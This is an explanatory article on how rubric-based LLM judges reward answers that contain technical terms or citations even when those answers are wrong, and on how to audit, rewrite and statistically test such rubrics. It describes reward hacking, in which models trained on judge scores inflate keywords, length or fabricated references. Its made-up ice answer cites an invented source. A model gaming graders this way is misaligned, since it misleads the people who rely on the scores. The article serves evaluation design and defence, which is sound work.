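# Gaming of LLM-as-judge rubrics that reward technical terms or citations

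## How a rubric-scored answer can be wrong and still score well

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice more broadly, as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Expert graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the wording an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide when a question has many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to compare finished systems and to produce the reward a model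 learns from during training.

Many LLM judges score answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric makes a grade easier to inspect because a reader can see which criteria the answer met. But some criteria give credit for the presence of a technical term or a reference, and an answer can earn that credit even if its main claim is false.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer and the rubric, and sometimes a key (a reference answer or a list of correct facts) or documents for checking the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from an earlier survey, in which the judge's output can include a result, an explanation of the result and feedback for improving the answer.

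Giving the judge an answer key can make it much less likely to accept a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. In one published example, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately. Ten questions is a tiny sample and GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates should not be applied to current judges. But without a key, a judge still has only its own knowledge to check a confident wrong answer against.

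A judge using a rubric returns one verdict per criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical grading prompt, in which a single call covers the whole rubric and the judge gives a short explanation and a true-or-false value for each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that makes a separate call for each criterion, so that one verdict is less likely to influence the next. Its judge answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS and must give a reason. The reasons help an auditor, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation is an after-the-fact rationalisation and does not replace human review.

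### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a rubric has $n$ criteria. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge passes the answer on that criterion and 0 if it does not. The usual score is the normalised weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps $S$ between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable across questions whose rubrics differ in length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a training reward, and *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for systems that research a question and write a report, uses it for evaluation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the plain or weighted sum as the default way to combine criteria. Some variants include penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, give undesirable properties a negative weight, divide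 by the sum of the positive weights only, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.

When a rubric score is a sum, points earned on one item can make up for points lost on another. Gunjal and colleagues print a chemistry rubric that illustrates this. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, with reasons and examples. Naming the right solvent, ethanol, earns 5 points, and explaining that like dissolves like earns another 5. The role of solubility constants, emulsifiers and the chemical properties of the substances are worth 4 points each, and extra detail is worth 2. The total is 24, leaving aside one small penalty item.

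An answer that wrongly names benzene but covers everything else could reach 19 of the 24 points, or 79%. A stricter judge would also withhold the 4 points for chemical properties, because that criterion requires an analysis that justifies the observed difference, but the wrong answer would still have 15. The reference answer supplied with the question, "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene," would earn 5. These totals are calculated from the printed weights; Gunjal and colleagues did not grade such answers. A low mark for the one-sentence reference answer is defensible because the question asks for reasons, but a mark three times as high for an answer that gets the solvent wrong is much harder to defend.

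### Presence criteria and correctness criteria

An answer meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as a topic, term, disclaimer or reference. It meets a correctness criterion only if what it asserts is true or matches a stated answer key. In the boric acid rubric, the item on the right solvent is a correctness criterion that includes the key. The item requiring the answer to account for the role of solubility constants is close to a pure presence criterion.

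Whether a criterion tests presence or correctness depends on its wording. "Mentions density" is a presence criterion, and "states that ice is less dense than water" is a correctness criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence-based criteria carried most of the weight in the rubrics they examined, but they included items that check for a specific assertion, many of which would count as correctness criteria here.

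Evaluators have decent reasons for writing presence criteria, the first being that they take less work. Someone who knows no physics can check whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonding. Gunjal and colleagues want every rubric item to be assessable "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge". A correctness criterion can meet that requirement only if somebody who knows the subject has written the right answer into it, which takes longer than listing topics. Automatic rubric writing can also encourage presence criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, has instructions to keep specific facts and values but discard proposed criteria that are "not objectively gradable". That rule is sensible, but it is most likely to remove points that take expert judgement to grade.

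Graders also agree more easily on whether an answer mentions something than on whether it is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply expert-written rubrics to the output of three research systems. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, and on 14–15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. These categories don't correspond exactly to correctness and presence, but the results suggest the same pattern. Agreement makes a score reliable, a term Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from the social sciences to mean that repeated measurements give the same result. It doesn't make the score valid, which means that it reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, two judges can agree every time that an answer mentions density even if the answer is wrong.

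Presence criteria are avoidable. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses a published set of 3,934 criteria for 100 research tasks. The set's creators classified 2,048 of the criteria under factual accuracy and 475 under citations.

The best argument for presence criteria is that, among honest answers, those that meet them are often better. People who understand why ice floats tend to use the subject's vocabulary. In an invented example, 100 people explain why ice floats without having seen the rubric, and 60 of them are right. The phrase "crystal lattice" appears in 48 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. So 48 of the 56 answers with the phrase are right (86%), compared with 60% of all answers.

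If all hundred learn that the phrase earns points, they will all use it, but their understanding of physics won't change. An answer with the phrase will then be right 60% of the time, which is what a grader would have guessed without reading it.

Selecting answers by score can have the same effect, even if no one knows the rubric. If a developer generates twenty answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will tend to contain more of whatever the rubric rewards, whether or not it is correct. Training against the score repeats this selection many thousands of times.

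*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the incentive to game a rubric to the weighted sum, in which each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and a model can produce the reminder with almost no effort. The experimenters tested this before training anything, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic added nothing. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, which is hard to tell from noise because paraphrasing alone moved the score by about one point. The judge in that experiment therefore rewarded specific, recognisable terms, which a technical vocabulary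 supplies, rather than any relevant-sounding words.

### Three answers about ice

The example used throughout is the question "Why does ice float on water?" The three answers, the rubric and the scores are made up, and no model wrote the answers or judge graded them.

- Answer A: "Ice is less dense than liquid water. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so the same amount of water takes up more room as ice. That is why ice floats."
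- Answer B: "Ice has a hydrogen-bonded crystal lattice, which packs the molecules more tightly than in the liquid. This gives ice a higher density, and surface tension at the water's surface holds it up. Source: Harrowby and Linnet, *Surface Support of Dense Ice*, 2011 [invented reference]."
- Answer C: "In ice, hydrogen bonding holds the molecules in an open crystal lattice, where they sit farther apart on average than in the liquid. Ice therefore has a lower density, about 0.92 grams per cubic centimetre against 1.00 for water, and floats. Source: a chemistry textbook, at the page that gives both densities."

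Answers A and C are both correct. A is plain, while C explains more and cites a textbook, which stands in for a real work that supports its figures. Answer B gets every important step wrong. Hydrogen bonding does hold ice in a crystal lattice, but the lattice is more loosely packed than liquid water, so ice is less dense, and surface tension doesn't keep an ice cube afloat.

The rubric has five criteria worth two points each.

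| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions density | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions hydrogen bonding | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the term "crystal lattice" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cites a source | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Is clearly written | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The normalised scores for answers A, B and C are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0, so the rubric gives B the same score as C and a far higher one than A. Every verdict in the table is correct under the criteria as written. Answer B does mention density, but it gets the comparison backwards. The criterion for clear writing concerns how good the answer is at something, not whether it contains something, but a grader can still apply it without knowing whether ice is denser than water.

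One correctness criterion would not be enough to put this right. Add "states that ice is less dense than water", again for two points, and A rises to 6 and C to 12. Answer B stays at 10, behind C at last but still well ahead of A. (Claim-level scoring, which checks each factual claim in an answer separately, gives the three a quite different order.)

### Where the fault can lie

When an answer like B beats an answer like A, the problem may be the rubric itself. In the table, the criteria reward vocabulary, so even a flawless judge would give B full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues call such cases rubric-design limitations. A more capable judge will not help, since it would apply the same criteria more faithfully.

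A judge can also misapply a sound criterion. Suppose the rubric requires the answer to explain that hydrogen bonding holds the molecules farther apart in ice than in the liquid. Answer B claims the opposite and should fail. But one sentence of B mentions hydrogen bonding, the lattice and the spacing of molecules, and a careless judge may pass it because it covers the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure, where the verifier is the judge. They classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it. In 21.1% of these cases, the judge had checked for the broad topic instead of the precise claim.

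How often a judge wrongly passes a criterion depends heavily on the model. Measured against the majority of the same panel, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, wrongly passed 19.8% of all the science criteria it checked, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 4.1%. The panel also consists of language models, so these rates measure disagreement with better judges, which may themselves be wrong.

The wording of the judge's instructions probably contributes. Under a prompt printed in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge decides whether the answer "adequately covers" each criterion. That phrase could encourage it to check only whether the answer addresses the topic, although the prompt later directs it to numerical values and specific claims. The judge in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has a middle verdict, "partially_meets",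 for an answer that touches on the topic "with wrong specifics or insufficient detail". A false answer can therefore receive the same verdict as a true but vague one, and it earns points if that verdict carries any. Clearer instructions may not fully solve the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often follow their own reading of a criterion over the definition in the prompt.

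The remaining possibility is that something the rubric never mentions sways the judge. Even if the rubric's criteria are sound and none of them concerns sources, the judge may more readily believe B's account of the lattice because a reference follows it. This is authority bias, a tendency to score an answer higher because it invokes a source or an expert, whatever the source contains. Length can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list and insert the new version above the old one, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. These judges compared whole answers without a rubric, and all three models are old, so the experiment is evidence that the effect exists but not of its size today. More recently,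 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed that plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can observe how they trigger reward hacking in training, where the measured score rises but the quality it stands for does not.

A single bad score can have more than one of these causes, and they can't be identified from the score alone. Two checks help narrow them down. The first is whether a careful person who knows the physics and applies the criterion exactly as written would also have to pass B. If so, the criterion needs rewriting. If that person would fail B but the judge passes it, the second check is to delete the invented reference, leave every claim about ice unchanged, and run the judge again several times. If the judge now fails B, the reference was probably responsible for the pass. If B still passes,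 the judge is probably misreading the criterion, though another feature of the text, such as its vocabulary, could also be responsible.

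## Finding and rewriting criteria that wording alone can meet

A designer can audit a rubric before scoring any answers by imagining a fluent writer who has memorised the terms in a chemistry glossary but none of the definitions, and who is willing to make up a reference. This writer knows that "density", "hydrogen bonding" and "crystal lattice" belong in an answer about ice, but not how they relate. For each criterion, the designer asks whether a careful grader who applied it exactly as written would have to pass this writer. The designer then adds up the weights of the criteria where the answer is yes.

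In the ice rubric, the writer passes all five criteria and scores 10 out of 10. This total is the most that an answer without any understanding can earn. It includes points for clear writing, which is reasonable to reward, so a criterion that adds to the total isn't necessarily a bad one. Adding "states that ice is less dense than water" lowers the writer's score to 10 out of 12, or 83%, though the writer could also meet the new criterion by guessing which is denser, with roughly even odds.

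Some criteria in real rubrics are harder to classify. In the boric acid rubric that Gunjal and colleagues printed, wording alone could meet the items on solubility constants, emulsifiers and extra detail, which are worth 10 of the 24 points (42%). Another item asks for an explanation of "like dissolves like", but a lenient grader would probably accept the phrase itself, raising the total to 15 points (63%). Recording both totals is better than arguing over the borderline item, because the gap shows how much the score depends on the judge's strictness. High totals seem to be common, since presence criteria carried most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

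### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Presence criteria are one of several rubric faults, and a careless fix can replace one fault with another. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine faults in its Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The researchers, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, collected 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model proposed categories from the experts' written critiques, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. The examples about ice below are invented.

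| Failure mode | Fault | Example for the ice question |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on the grader's taste | "Explains the physics well" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "All figures are correct" |
| Non-atomic | One verdict covers several requirements | "Explains density and hydrogen bonding, with a source" |
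| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | Nothing asks which of the two is denser |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | "Gives the density of ice to four decimal places" |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Says ice is less dense" and "Says water is denser" |
| Hackable | Padding can earn a top score | "Uses at least five scientific terms" |
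| Misaligned | The criterion grades something the task didn't ask for, or assumes something false | "Explains why ice sinks in alcohol" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the essential one | 1 point for the density comparison, 5 for headings |

RIFT calls a rubric hackable if a responder could easily reach a top score by inflating things like length, repeated keywords or the number of citations, without making the answer more correct or relevant. Warning signs include giving most of the points for having more of something and rewarding an answer for claiming a quality without evidence. The guidance also covers rubrics that count references but don't require them to support specific claims. A minimum number of items is acceptable if other conditions make padding useless, for example if each item must be distinct and tied to a particular claim.

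This label applies to a whole rubric, so it is less sensitive than the glossary test. A rubric with one strict criterion and six presence criteria might avoid the label because vocabulary alone couldn't earn full marks, but the six criteria would still let a wrong answer score well. The original ice rubric is hackable under any reading of the term, and it is also missing a criterion for the direction of the density comparison.

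### Asking a panel what is essential

The glossary test relies on one person's judgement. The content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for checking the items in a test, brings in a panel. Each of $N$ experts votes on whether an item is essential. If $n_e$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is +1 if everyone votes yes, 0 if the panel splits evenly and −1 if nobody votes yes. With five experts, four votes give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. Suppose the panel reviews the original ice rubric and casts four votes for density, three for hydrogen bonding, one each for "crystal lattice" and clear writing, and none for citing a source. The ratios are 0.6, 0.2, −0.6, −0.6 and −1, with a mean of −0.28, so the panel considers most of this rubric optional.

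Aich and colleagues tested whether the mean ratio and 16 other signals respond to known faults. They started with 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, which sets professional tasks such as writing a report, and half from Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks. They then damaged the rubrics, one failure mode at a time. Eight of the modes change the criteria themselves. Applying each of these to half the criteria in every rubric gave 480 damaged versions. Applying each to a quarter and then to three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics gave another 240, for 720 in total.

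A language model made most of the edits that damaged the rubrics. To make a criterion hackable, its instructions were to replace the real test with a surface feature that is easy to inflate, such as keywords, headings, length, "citation-like formatting" or "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it". A different model, GPT-5.5, then scored both the clean and the damaged rubrics.

Hackable rewriting had the largest effect of any mode on any signal. With half the criteria rewritten, the mean content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to +1, fell by 0.80 for the GDPval rubrics and 0.61 for the Terminal-Bench ones. The standardised effect was *d* = −2.83, so the average fall was nearly three times the standard deviation. Rewriting a further quarter of the criteria lowered the mean by roughly 0.39. However, the ratio also fell steeply for rigid (*d* = −2.04) and misaligned (*d* = −1.85)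 criteria. A designer can therefore infer from a low mean that many criteria are irrelevant, but somebody still has to read them to find out why.

GPT-5.5 simulated the panel in this experiment by writing five one-line expert profiles for each task and then voting in each role. For a review of ambulance records, the profiles included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. When three other language models repeated the scoring, the effect of hackable criteria was almost as large (−2.51), so a quirk of GPT-5.5 probably doesn't explain it. But the models could still share a mistaken idea of what a job requires. For a rubric with real consequences, it would be worth having at least a few human specialists vote on a sample of the criteria.

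Deliberately damaged criteria are probably easier to detect than naturally flawed ones. A model told to replace a sound test with a keyword count will produce something crude, and it did this to as many as three quarters of the criteria at once. People who write presence criteria in good faith, however, tend to pick topics that matter. "Mentions density" got four votes out of five in the example above because density is essential to the question, even though the criterion accepts any statement about it. Experts who vote on the topic will approve such a criterion, so the panel needs to see its exact wording and an answer like B that would pass it.

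The experiment also measured only the rubrics, not the answers graded with them. A simulated panel found hackable criteria less essential, but the experiment doesn't show how many wrong answers those criteria let through. That number depends on the judge and on who is trying to score well.

Aich and colleagues then tested whether the signals could identify the type of fault as well as detect it. They trained a simple linear classifier on how the 17 signals changed between each clean rubric and its damaged version. On tasks it hadn't seen, the classifier identified the right type of fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong general model, scored 56.7% when given only the task and the rubric.

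This comparison favors the classifier, which could see how each rubric had changed from its clean original. Opus 4.8 had no original to compare with, and it could also answer "none". A designer with a single draft has no original either. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that using the signals without a clean original would require norms from a larger population of rubrics.

Opus 4.8 recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and called far too many rubrics misaligned. Some of these judgements may have been fair, since "undamaged" only means that nobody had tampered with the rubric. Still, a designer who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric should expect it to find something most of the time. The glossary question is narrower, and asking it about one criterion at a time may work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

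### How much a wrong answer keeps

Sound criteria can still add up to a bad score if the weights are wrong. Aich and colleagues measure this with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and passing everything else. A criterion counts as essential, or core, if its content validity ratio is above zero. When all the weights are positive, the formula is

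$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \min_{i \in C} \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $C$ is the set of core criteria. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the essential one keeps 80%.

In the 60 expert rubrics, retention averaged 95%, partly because the rubrics were long. They had about 15 criteria each, judging by how many the experimenters removed when they deleted half, and equal weights on 15 criteria would already give 93%. It is more worrying that in 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. A designer has to check the weights arithmetically, because reading the criteria won't reveal this problem. When the experimenters moved weight from core to minor criteria without changing any text, 16 of the 17 signals didn't change.

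Suppose the pass mark is 60% and four minor criteria are worth two points each. An essential criterion must then be worth more than 5.3 points to ensure that any answer failing it also fails overall. Weighting can't do this for three essential criteria, because each would need more than 40% of the total weight.

Failure score retention assumes that each criterion's wording tests what the designer intended. In the original ice rubric it is 80%, because density is a core criterion worth a fifth of the points. But answer B passes "mentions density" and keeps 100%, so the designer has to fix the wording before the figure is much use.

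### Writing criteria that require a claim

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is a good source of worked examples. It contains 223 professional tasks, on subjects such as acquisitions and clinical pharmacy, in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. Before writing a rubric, Maloo recorded the mistakes that experts expected, about eight per task. A rubric was too easy if an answer that made those mistakes could still pass the mandatory criteria. This is a harder test than the glossary test because the imagined writer understands the vocabulary and reasons plausibly to the wrong conclusion.

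Of the 1,131 mandatory criteria, 28% check that the answer avoids a specific trap and 15% require it to explain a mechanism. In 74% of the tasks, at least one mandatory criterion names a wrong answer to avoid. One task concerns a blockchain loyalty scheme that is 90% complete after \$5 million of spending, but whose market has collapsed. The mandatory criteria require the answer to recommend immediate termination, treat the \$5 million as irrelevant to the decision, and reject a trial launch. An answer that warned about the sunk cost fallacy by name but then proposed a small trial would fail.

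Maloo also shows criteria before and after revision. For a task about announcing layoffs, one draft criterion required the answer to identify the surviving employees as the audience. An answer could have met this criterion by restating the task. The revised version also requires the answer to explain that these employees are the audience because they determine the company's future and might leave.

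The same methods repair the ice rubric. In the table below, each criterion is again worth two points.

| Old criterion | Rewritten criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions density | States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (none) | Gives that difference as the reason ice floats; an appeal to surface tension fails | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions hydrogen bonding; uses the term "crystal lattice" | Explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules farther apart in ice than in the liquid; a claim of tighter packing fails | 0 | 0 | 2 |
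| Cites a source | Cites a work that gives densities supporting the comparison | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Is clearly written | Unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Answer B drops from 10 points to 2, and the plain but correct answer A now scores higher. The glossary writer can count on only the 2 points for clear writing.

Most importantly, each criterion now states the claim an answer has to make. People can still learn the rubric and write to it, but to meet "states that ice is less dense than liquid water" they have to tell the reader something true. Requiring the mechanism also makes guessing harder, because a writer may guess whether ice or water is denser but is much less likely to guess how hydrogen bonds cause the difference.

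Changing "mentions density" to "correctly explains density" replaces a hackable criterion with ungrounded verification, because the judge must now decide what is correct without an answer key. Writing the correct proposition about density into the criterion supplies that key. Ungrounded verification is easy to overlook. In the experiment by Aich and colleagues, Opus 4.8 identified none of the 60 rubrics with this kind of damage. No single signal moved much either, although the classifier caught 78% of them from the combined pattern of signals.

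Naming the tempting wrong answer helps when a judge checks for the topic instead of the claim, because it gives the judge something specific to reject. But it should accompany a positive requirement, since an empty answer would meet a criterion like "Does not say that surface tension holds ice up." Maloo avoids this problem by giving zero to any answer that fails even one mandatory criterion, so an answer that omits the main point earns nothing. In a plain weighted sum, answers that say very little gain points from every criterion that only requires avoiding an error.

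A compound criterion needs splitting because a single verdict can't represent a half-right answer. Given "explains density and hydrogen bonding, with a source", one judge may fail answer A for its missing parts while another passes it for the part it gets right. Automatic measures of rubric quality may not detect this problem. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the rubric's measured relevance rose because each merged item touched on more of the task. Maloo allows one exception, a claim joined to its reason, on the grounds that the two form a single insight. The second rewritten criterion for ice uses this exception to join density and floating. Some of the revised criteria in Maloo go beyond this exception by asking for three separate pieces of data at once, and would be better split into three items.

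Rewording the citation criterion isn't enough, because a judge has to see the cited work, or at least look it up, to know whether it gives the densities. Without that access, the criterion is ungrounded again and the judge will probably check only that a reference is there. A designer should drop the criterion if they can't provide access or if the task never asked for sources, as the ice question didn't. RIFT's guidance gives an example of a misaligned rubric, which demands five academic citations in a haiku. Without the citation criterion, A scores 6 out of 8, B scores 2 and C scores 8.

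Rewriting the criteria doesn't change their weights, so an answer that failed only the first of the five new ones would still keep 80% of the score. In Maloo's results, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the 16 models tested, failed at least one mandatory criterion on 158 tasks but still met about 60% of the thoroughness criteria on them. If the criteria were simply added up, much of that work on the wrong problem would have earned credit. The percentages are rough because they come from a single judge model and no human experts attempted the tasks for comparison.

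### When the vocabulary is part of the test

A fair objection is that some questions are meant to test terminology. A chemistry teacher may want students to use "hydrogen bond" properly, and a client may rely on a lawyer's choice of words. In Maloo's approach to business tasks, the judge looks for the reasoning, so an answer about misaligned incentives can pass without the phrase "principal-agent problem". This approach suits a benchmark of judgement but would not work for a test of vocabulary.

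German law exams are a useful test of the objection because form matters a great deal in them. Students must name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts (subsumption), and then conclude. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) is a benchmark built from such exams, with a 100-point rubric in ten parts. Language and legal terminology are worth 3 points. An answer earns all 3 for precise, legally sound usage, regardless of how many legal terms it contains, and drops to 1 or 0 for frequent misleading wording or wrong terms.

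Most of the credit for knowing a term comes from other parts of the rubric, which give up to 15 points for correct definitions and rules and up to another 15 for applying them to the facts. The judge's instructions also include a general rule: "No points for mere buzzwords without definition / subsumption." A student who knows only that a legal term belongs in the answer should therefore earn almost nothing for using it.

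Nagl and colleagues didn't test the rule separately; they say they validated the rubric and the judge's prompt only as a pair. There is some indirect evidence that the rule works. On 45 solutions that people also graded blind, the judge gave less credit than the human graders to answers that shared a lot of wording with the reference solution, whereas a judge that rewarded familiar phrases would have given them more. But the sample is small, and a judge that used a narrower range of marks could produce the same pattern.

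Terminology and formal correctness were also among the criteria on which the judge and the human graders agreed least. Giving terminology little weight limits the harm. Removing terminology, organisation and formal correctness, worth 10 points in total, did not change the ranking of the 12 systems on either set of exam cases. A designer who only wants to rank systems could therefore probably leave such criteria out, though someone teaching students has a reason to keep them.

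A terminology criterion should test a distinction that people get wrong. For example, a chemistry rubric could replace "uses the term hydrogen bond" with "uses hydrogen bond for the attraction between neighbouring water molecules, not for the bond between hydrogen and oxygen inside each molecule". The question should also make clear to students that terminology counts, or the criterion becomes rigid.

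An answer can use technical terms correctly and still give a wrong explanation. Answer B uses "hydrogen-bonded" and "crystal lattice" properly, so it might deserve a point or so for vocabulary. Under a rule like the one in the German rubric, it wouldn't get even that, because it never defines either term and misapplies both in explaining why ice floats.

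## Testing whether added terms or references change a judge's score

Technical wording or a reference may sway the judge even when every criterion asks for the right claim, and rereading the rubric won't reveal this. To find out, the designer has to give the judge two versions of the same answer, one with the extra wording or reference and one without, and compare the scores.

### Setting up the paired test

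The test starts with answers that have been checked without the judge, for example against an answer key. Wrong answers matter most, because the test measures how many more of them pass after someone adds technical terms or references. It should also include some correct answers. If a plain, correct answer fails until someone adds a reference, the judge is underrating plain answers.

The designer then copies each answer several times and makes one kind of edit to each copy. The table shows these edits for an invented wrong answer: "Ice is denser than liquid water because its molecules sit closer together. The water's surface holds it up."

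| Version | Edit |
|---|---|
| Filler | Add "People have often wondered about this while watching ice on a lake." |
| Real, relevant reference | Cite a chemistry textbook, at the page that gives the densities of ice and water |
| Real, irrelevant reference | Cite a textbook on bridge design |
| Invented reference | Cite the made-up work by Harrowby and Linnet from answer B |
| Term used correctly | Change "its molecules sit closer together" to "its intermolecular spacing is smaller" |
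| Term used incorrectly | Change "its molecules sit closer together" to "its isotopes sit closer together" |

A reference makes an answer longer, and length alone can change a judge's score. The filler sentence adds about as many words as a reference but contains no source and no claim about why ice floats. The filler version, not the original, is therefore the right baseline for the versions with references. The two vocabulary edits don't need filler, since each new phrase has as many words as the one it replaces.

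Testing three kinds of reference helps to explain a change in score. If all three raise the score equally, the judge is probably responding only to the presence of a reference. If only the relevant textbook raises it, the judge has at least compared the title with the topic. If real works raise it more than invented ones, the judge may recognise them from its training data.

The relevant textbook contradicts the wrong answer, so a judge that could open it would have a reason to mark the answer down. Adding the same reference to a correct answer improves it, so a higher overall score isn't evidence of bias. A different verdict on the answer's claims about density is still evidence of bias.

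Using a technical term correctly doesn't change the claim, so the judge's verdict on it shouldn't change either. Using one incorrectly adds an error, so a lower score is fair. A higher score for the misused term is strong evidence that the judge rewards vocabulary regardless of meaning.

If the rubric gives points for citing a source, the designer should record the verdict on each criterion separately and run the comparison on the correctness criteria.

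A language model can make the edits quickly, but it may correct the mistake or add a new claim. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, told their rewriting model not to change the core meaning or correct factual errors. Somebody should still compare the versions afterwards. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had three people rate each of 250 pairs in which a model had changed an answer's tone. On a scale where 3 means "equivalent", the average was 3.02 for factual consistency and 2.97 for overall quality, so the rewriting had little effect on either on average.

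### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose a designer runs the test on 200 wrong answers (the numbers are made up). The judge passes 30 of them with filler added and 62 with an invented reference added. The false-positive rate is therefore 16 percentage points higher with the reference, at 31% rather than 15%.

| | Pass with reference | Fail with reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with filler | 24 | 6 | 30 |
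| Fail with filler | 38 | 132 | 170 |
| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

The McNemar test checks whether a difference like this could be chance. It ignores the 156 answers whose verdict stayed the same and looks only at the 44 that changed. If the reference made no difference, those 44 should split about evenly between new passes and new fails, like tosses of a fair coin. Write $b$ for the number that newly pass and $c$ for the number that newly fail. The test statistic is

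$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(38-6)^2}{44} \approx 23.3$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 23.3 or higher about once in a million times. The formula is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when few verdicts change, say fewer than 25. In that case, the designer can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

A small probability doesn't mean a large effect, so it's worth calculating a range for the rise itself. With $n$ answers, the standard error is

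$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{44-5.12}}{200} \approx 0.031$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 22 points. Even the low end would worry most people who rely on the scores.

A smaller test could easily miss the same effect. With 30 wrong answers instead of 200, the same rates would give about six new passes and one new fail. Chance alone would split seven changes at least that unevenly one time in eight. The answers should also come from different questions, because the statistical test treats each pair as independent, and twenty answers to one question may all change for the same reason.

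Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so a few of the 44 changes may have nothing to do with the reference. To measure this, the designer can run the filler version twice. On the second run, 7 answers might newly pass and 6 newly fail, which makes 13 changes but a net gain of only one pass, compared with a net gain of 32 when the reference is added. Some of the published experiments report only the number of changes or only their direction.

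When a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 instead of pass or fail, the designer averages the change in each answer's score. The original scores then need to be well below 10, because an answer that already has a 9 can gain at most one point from an added reference, however much the judge favors references.

### Early experiments with invented references

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests of authority bias. It found that fabricated citations could make judges less accurate, and later researchers started from this finding. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reused the dataset and describes it as 142 questions, each with one clean answer and four that GPT had altered to introduce a bias.

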